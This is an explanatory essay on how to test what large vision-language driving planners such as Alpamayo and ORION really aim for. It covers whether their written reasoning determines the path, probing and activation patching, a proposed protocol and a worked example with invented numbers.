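A planner like NVIDIA's Alpamayo writes out its reasoning before it generates each path. This text can show what the planner is aiming for only if the reasoning determines the path.

A model could write "slowing for the stopped van" and then slow down because of those words. It could also choose the speed from the camera images and its own recent motion, and write a sentence that happens to match. These cases are hard to tell apart when the sentence and the path agree. In CW-Net, the last part of the planner has to rely on the named concepts. A language-based planner's path isn't guaranteed to depend on its sentence if the part that generates the path can also use the images directly.

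ORION can plan a path without first describing the scene in words. In Babu and colleagues' tests, its planning token comes straight after a fixed prompt. The language model still contributes a great deal, since the error falls from layer to layer, but it does so through activations that nobody has translated into words.

Meaningful concepts can also affect a model's actions without appearing in any text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) found this in a robot-arm model that outputs only movements. A written reason might leave out such concepts.

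Tomov warns that natural-language explanations may be understandable but inaccurate, but doesn't describe an experiment. The studies of ORION and of the single-camera planner don't test written reasoning either, so they give no estimate of how often a driving model's stated reason is the real one.

The most direct way to check whether the written reason affects the path is to keep the images and the car's motion the same, replace the reason, and generate the path again. If the model wrote "yielding to the cyclist" and replacing it with "the road ahead is clear" leaves the path the same, the sentence had little effect in that scene. If the path changes, the text can affect it, but that doesn't show that the original sentence was the reason for the original path. The model may have treated the new sentence as an instruction.

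Even an accurate sentence, such as "slowing for the cyclist", would usually describe a scene feature or a manoeuvre, but not the aim behind it.

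## How to test what a large driving planner aims at

The Sokoban and chess studies relied on conveniences that aren't available with a driving planner. An investigator can find a substitute for each, but every substitute weakens the result.

| What the games offered | Possible substitute on the road | What the tester loses |
|---|---|---|
| Activations laid out like the board | A grid around the ego vehicle, or the activations belonging to each nearby vehicle | Coarse cells hide small movements, and a large planner may mix several vehicles together |
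| A few discrete moves | Named manoeuvres, or ranges of speed and distance | The tester sets the boundaries, and nearly identical paths can fall on either side |
| A known best line | Scenes where a written aim clearly favours one manoeuvre | No engine can confirm that the planner's choice was a mistake |
| Deterministic rules | A simulator, run several times from the same start | Results depend on how the simulated drivers react |
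| A goal fixed by the game | A written list of rival aims | The planner's real aim may not be on the list |
| Open weights | Released research planners | The findings may not hold for the planner in a commercial car |

The most important difference from chess is probably that driving has no known best line against which to check a planner's choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* could establish that Leela's quiet moves were errors by running a search on every puzzle. If a planner waits behind a slow van that a human driver overtook, the recording of that driver doesn't show that waiting was a mistake. A test of a driving planner therefore has to look at its choices between acceptable manoeuvres instead of counting mistakes.

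Simulators also limit which choices a tester can see. Jeon and colleagues left out every recording with traffic lights or overpasses because their simulator couldn't handle them, so they would have missed any behavior that appears only at red lights.

### Networks with billions of parameters

A planner's size is less of an obstacle to testing than one might expect. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching on six robot policies with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. They ran over 420,000 robot attempts, nearly all simulated, on eight data-centre chips and three consumer graphics cards.

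In the main experiment, the researchers recorded a policy's activations during one task and wrote them into the network, step by step, while it ran on a different scene and instruction. On π0.5, a policy with 3 billion parameters, the robot followed the recorded task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Random directions of the same size had no more effect than chance. A physical arm followed the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still reached for the old position in all 50 trials.

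Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates rather than a concept of the task. Their test is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer part of the network with recorded activations. These layers are so near the output that the activations may be little more than recorded movements. Without the edit, the same arm reached for the object in its new position. Someone who patched the last layers of a driving planner could similarly replay a lane change and learn very little about why the planner changes lanes.

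The results also differ between networks and between measures. For GR00T N1.5, another policy with 3 billion parameters, the recorded task won 57.0% of the time when the researchers compared the robot's commands, but only 6.7% when they compared its hand speed. A tester should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

In every policy that takes instructions, a probe could distinguish kinds of instruction with over 99% accuracy, even where the instruction had little influence. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 trials. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) therefore measures both how far the activations shift when the wording changes and how much patching affects the action. This separates a network that doesn't represent a change in the instruction from one that represents it but doesn't act on it.

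Among driving planners, internal studies have reached ORION, whose language model has about 7 billion parameters. The largest Alpamayo model has about 34 billion, which at two bytes each take up 69 gigabytes, so it would just fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Storing activations can be a bigger problem. For a network of ORION's dimensions with 500 tokens, one frame produces

$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 500 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 131 \text{ megabytes},$$

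and 10,000 frames would fill 1.3 terabytes. Saving only the planning token reduces that to about 2.6 gigabytes.

These methods can therefore be run on a large network, but it is unknown whether they can reveal an aim in one. Researchers do not seem to have published a study in which they wrote a different plan into a driving planner of this size and then let it drive.

### What access a tester needs

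A tester who can only submit scenes and receive paths can run behavioural tests. Probing also requires reading the activations, and interventions require permission to change them. Tracing a plan to the weights requires access to the weights. At every level of access, the tester needs to know about any written rule that picks or rejects paths after the network has finished.

Even some behavioural tests need more access than sending a model a scene and getting back a path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran four released driving models on their own computers so that they could replace the reasoning each model writes before it produces a path. They rejected three other models because the designs didn't allow a clean edit. In one of those, OmniDrive, the part that produces the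 path doesn't use the written reasoning at all.

A company could allow most of this without handing over its weights by running the tester's scenes and edits on its own machines. The tester would need to choose the scenes and edits freely and receive all the results, including the failures.

### A proposed protocol

The protocol below is a proposal that combines published tests. Each step has a precedent in a game, a robot or a small driving policy, but nobody appears to have run all of them on one planner.

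1. Write down the rival aims before looking at any results. Each should be specific enough to calculate, such as metres gained along the route. The list should include at least one dull habit, such as staying in the same lane.

2. Build pairs of scenes. In the conflict scene, the rival aims call for different manoeuvres, both safe and legal. In its partner, one detail changes and the aims agree. A simulator makes this easy. For recorded video, Manalu and colleagues outlined an object in every frame, corrected the outlines by hand and used an image model to fill in the background. A tester should also erase something irrelevant of similar size, since the editing itself may shift the path.

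3. Train a probe for each quantity and test it on whole drives that it hasn't seen. Compare it with the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained network. Raw pixels are too weak a baseline for a camera planner, so the current positions and speeds of nearby cars should replace them. The labels also need to vary. Babu and colleagues couldn't usefully probe for the navigation command in overtaking scenes because about 99% of those scenes had the same one.

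4. Write each quantity into the activations, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, and repeat with random vectors of the same length. Include an edit that should work whatever the planner aims at, such as "stopped car directly ahead". Choose the layer and strength on a separate set of scenes.

5. Let the planner drive with the edit in place, and record what the car does. A change in a second probe's output isn't enough.

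6. Read the path at each layer to check for a late override, in which the final layers discard a manoeuvre that earlier layers favoured.

7. Repeat everything on new kinds of street and on other training runs. Jeon and colleagues trained three copies of each policy but probed only the best. With 10,000 scenes, the share of goals that their cloned policy reached had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points between copies, so one copy may be a poor guide to the others.

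An outsider can't retrain a planner with billions of parameters, so the nearest substitute is to compare released versions. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 share a design, but only Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning. A tester could therefore check whether an apparent aim is present in both.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the rival aims are to make progress towards the destination and to keep a gap to the car ahead.

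In each of 200 conflict scenes, the ego vehicle follows a van at 12 metres per second with a gap of 36 metres, or 3 seconds. The next lane moves at 16 metres per second and also leads to the destination. Changing lanes would gain 40 metres over the next ten seconds but reduce the gap to 32 metres, or 2 seconds, so it would help the vehicle make progress but not keep its distance. In the partner scenes, the car ahead in the next lane is 64 metres away, so changing lanes would serve both aims.

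Without intervention, the planner changes lanes in 60 of the conflict scenes and 172 of the partner scenes. A tendency to stay in lane can't explain that difference. But moving the other car also makes the lane look emptier, so the planner may be responding to that emptier appearance rather than to the gap.

The tester trains one probe to predict the gap the ego vehicle would have in the next lane after four seconds, and another to predict how much distance it would gain there. The gap edit changes the planner's internal state to represent a long gap, and the progress edit changes it to represent a large gain. Each edit should make lane changes more common if the planner uses that quantity to decide when to change lanes. As a control, the tester edits the state with a random vector, drawn anew for each scene.

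Because each scene gets both the edit and the control, the comparison depends on the scenes where the two disagree. Let $b$ be the number of scenes where the car changes lanes only with the edit, $c$ the number where it does so only with the random vector, and $n$ the total. The effect and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

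| | Gap edit | Progress edit |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes with the edit | 128 | 78 |
| Lane changes with a random vector | 70 | 70 |
| Only with the edit ($b$) | 72 | 26 |
| Only with the random vector ($c$) | 14 | 18 |
| Effect over the control (percentage points) | 29 | 4 |
| 95% interval | 21 to 37 | −2.5 to 10.5 |

For the gap edit, the effect is $58/200 = 0.29$, and the half-width of the interval is $1.96 \times \sqrt{86 - 16.8}\,/\,200 \approx 0.08$.

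These are the possible readings:

| Gap edit beats the control | Progress edit beats the control | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Supports keeping a gap |
| No | Yes | Supports making progress |
| Yes | Yes | Supports a mixture |
| No | No | Supports neither |

The invented results support the idea that the planner aims to keep a gap, but progress could still have a small influence, since its interval reaches 10.5 points. Narrowing that interval to 3 points either side would take about 930 scenes. If both edits had worked, the tester could vary the gap and the time saved until the car changed lanes half the time, which would measure how much delay the planner accepts for a longer gap. A result of "neither" would be informative only if the stopped-car edit had worked, because otherwise the edits may never have affected the controls.

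The interval also assumes that the 200 scenes are independent. They might instead come from 25 streets, each in eight versions like Bush and colleagues' Sokoban levels. If results on the same street then had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would be wider by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 7 \times 0.3} \approx 1.8$, and would put the gap effect between about 15 and 43 points.

Even the clearest result would apply only to scenes like these. It also wouldn't explain why the planner keeps a gap, since many rewards would produce the same choices.

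### How the test could mislead

The probe may learn to calculate the gap itself. If so, it will score nearly as well on the cars' current positions or on an untrained network, as Cruz found for Leela's seventh move. A large probe that does far better than a small one is another warning sign. If the score falls sharply when whole drives are held back for testing, this suggests that the probe was relying on nearly identical frames.

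An edit may also change how the planner drives by pushing its activations outside their normal range and damaging it. Random vectors of the same length will then work about as well as the trained one. The car may weave or leave the road, or drive badly in the partner scenes, where the edit should change little. Damage can be hard to see in the activations. In one test, Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the steps of a movement before rebuilding them with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's measured error was 5% or less, yet the policy's success rate dropped from 89.9% to 3.3%. In another policy, X-VLA, switching off any single layer reduced success to zero, so we can't learn anything specific about a layer from a failure after such an edit.

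The tester may have listed the wrong aims. The most likely sign of this is that the stopped-car edit works but neither aim's edit does. Other possible signs are that an unlisted feature predicts the unedited choices better than either aim, or that the aim that seems correct changes from one kind of street to another. Before running the experiment, the tester should measure the angle between the two probe vectors. If they are as close as Taş and Wagner's vectors for speed and vehicle type, the experiment can't separate the aims.

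Finally, the planner may use heuristics without representing the future. Then probes for future gaps will predict them no better than current positions and speeds do. Writing a future gap into the planner will have little effect on the driving, but writing in a present fact such as "car close by in the next lane" will change it. Jeon and colleagues' best reinforcement-learning policy may work like this, at least for other cars' positions four seconds ahead.

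A tester can check whether a planner looks ahead by building scenes in which the nearest cars have the same positions and speeds but different things are about to happen, for example because one scene has a queue further along the next lane. A planner that looks ahead should treat the scenes differently, though one that uses a heuristic about queues could do the same. If the planner ignores the queue, the tester can still describe which trade-offs it makes, but shouldn't expect to find an aim stored anywhere in it.

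### What behavioural testing offers for less

Manalu and colleagues tested whether a planner's stated decision affects its path, without reading any activations. They rewrote the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning to call for a different manoeuvre, such as nudging right instead of left. As a control, they paraphrased the original. Changing the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing did, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. For ORION, changing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing.

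They conclude that the models' reasoning is only weakly coupled to their driving. That seems right for ORION. For Alpamayo, the comparison with blanked cameras may be unfair, because a sentence about nudging left calls for only a small shift, perhaps half a metre. It would be better to compare how far the path moved with how far it should have moved if the model had followed the new sentence.

They also checked whether each model's path ended on the side given in its reasoning. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but Alpamayo 1.5's did in only 71 of 155, about what chance would give. Bends in the road may explain some of the mismatches, because a car that nudges right within its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left. Comparing each scene with a matched scene without the obstacle would remove the effect of the bend.

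Behavioural tests also need far fewer simulated drives. In the worked example, running all 400 scenes three times takes 1,200 drives. Two edits and their controls add 4,800. Choosing the layer and strength could add another 8,000, if eight layers and five strengths are tried on 50 separate scenes under the same four conditions. The total would then be 14,000 drives, nearly 12 times as many as the behavioural test alone.

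Babu and colleagues found that one pass through ORION's language model took about half a second on a data-centre chip. If each drive lasts 20 seconds and the planner replans ten times a second, the full protocol would take about 390 hours on one such chip, and the behavioural part about 33. These figures leave out the simulator and any written reasoning, which could add a lot. Even so, computing time is probably a smaller obstacle than getting access and building good scenes.

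Examining the network's internals isn't always worth the extra work. If a tester only wants to know whether the planner will accept a shorter gap to save time, they can find out directly by varying the gap and the time saved in simulation. Changing the scene can also separate many other explanations, and a tester should try this before looking inside the network.

Examining a planner's internals is most useful when two explanations predict the same driving but call for different repairs. For Alpamayo's collisions with stationary obstacles, Cercola and colleagues' probe suggests improving how the model uses visual information rather than its perception. Internal evidence can also point to failures that nobody thought to test for, such as the needlessly long routes that Taufeeque and colleagues predicted from the Sokoban agent's weights.
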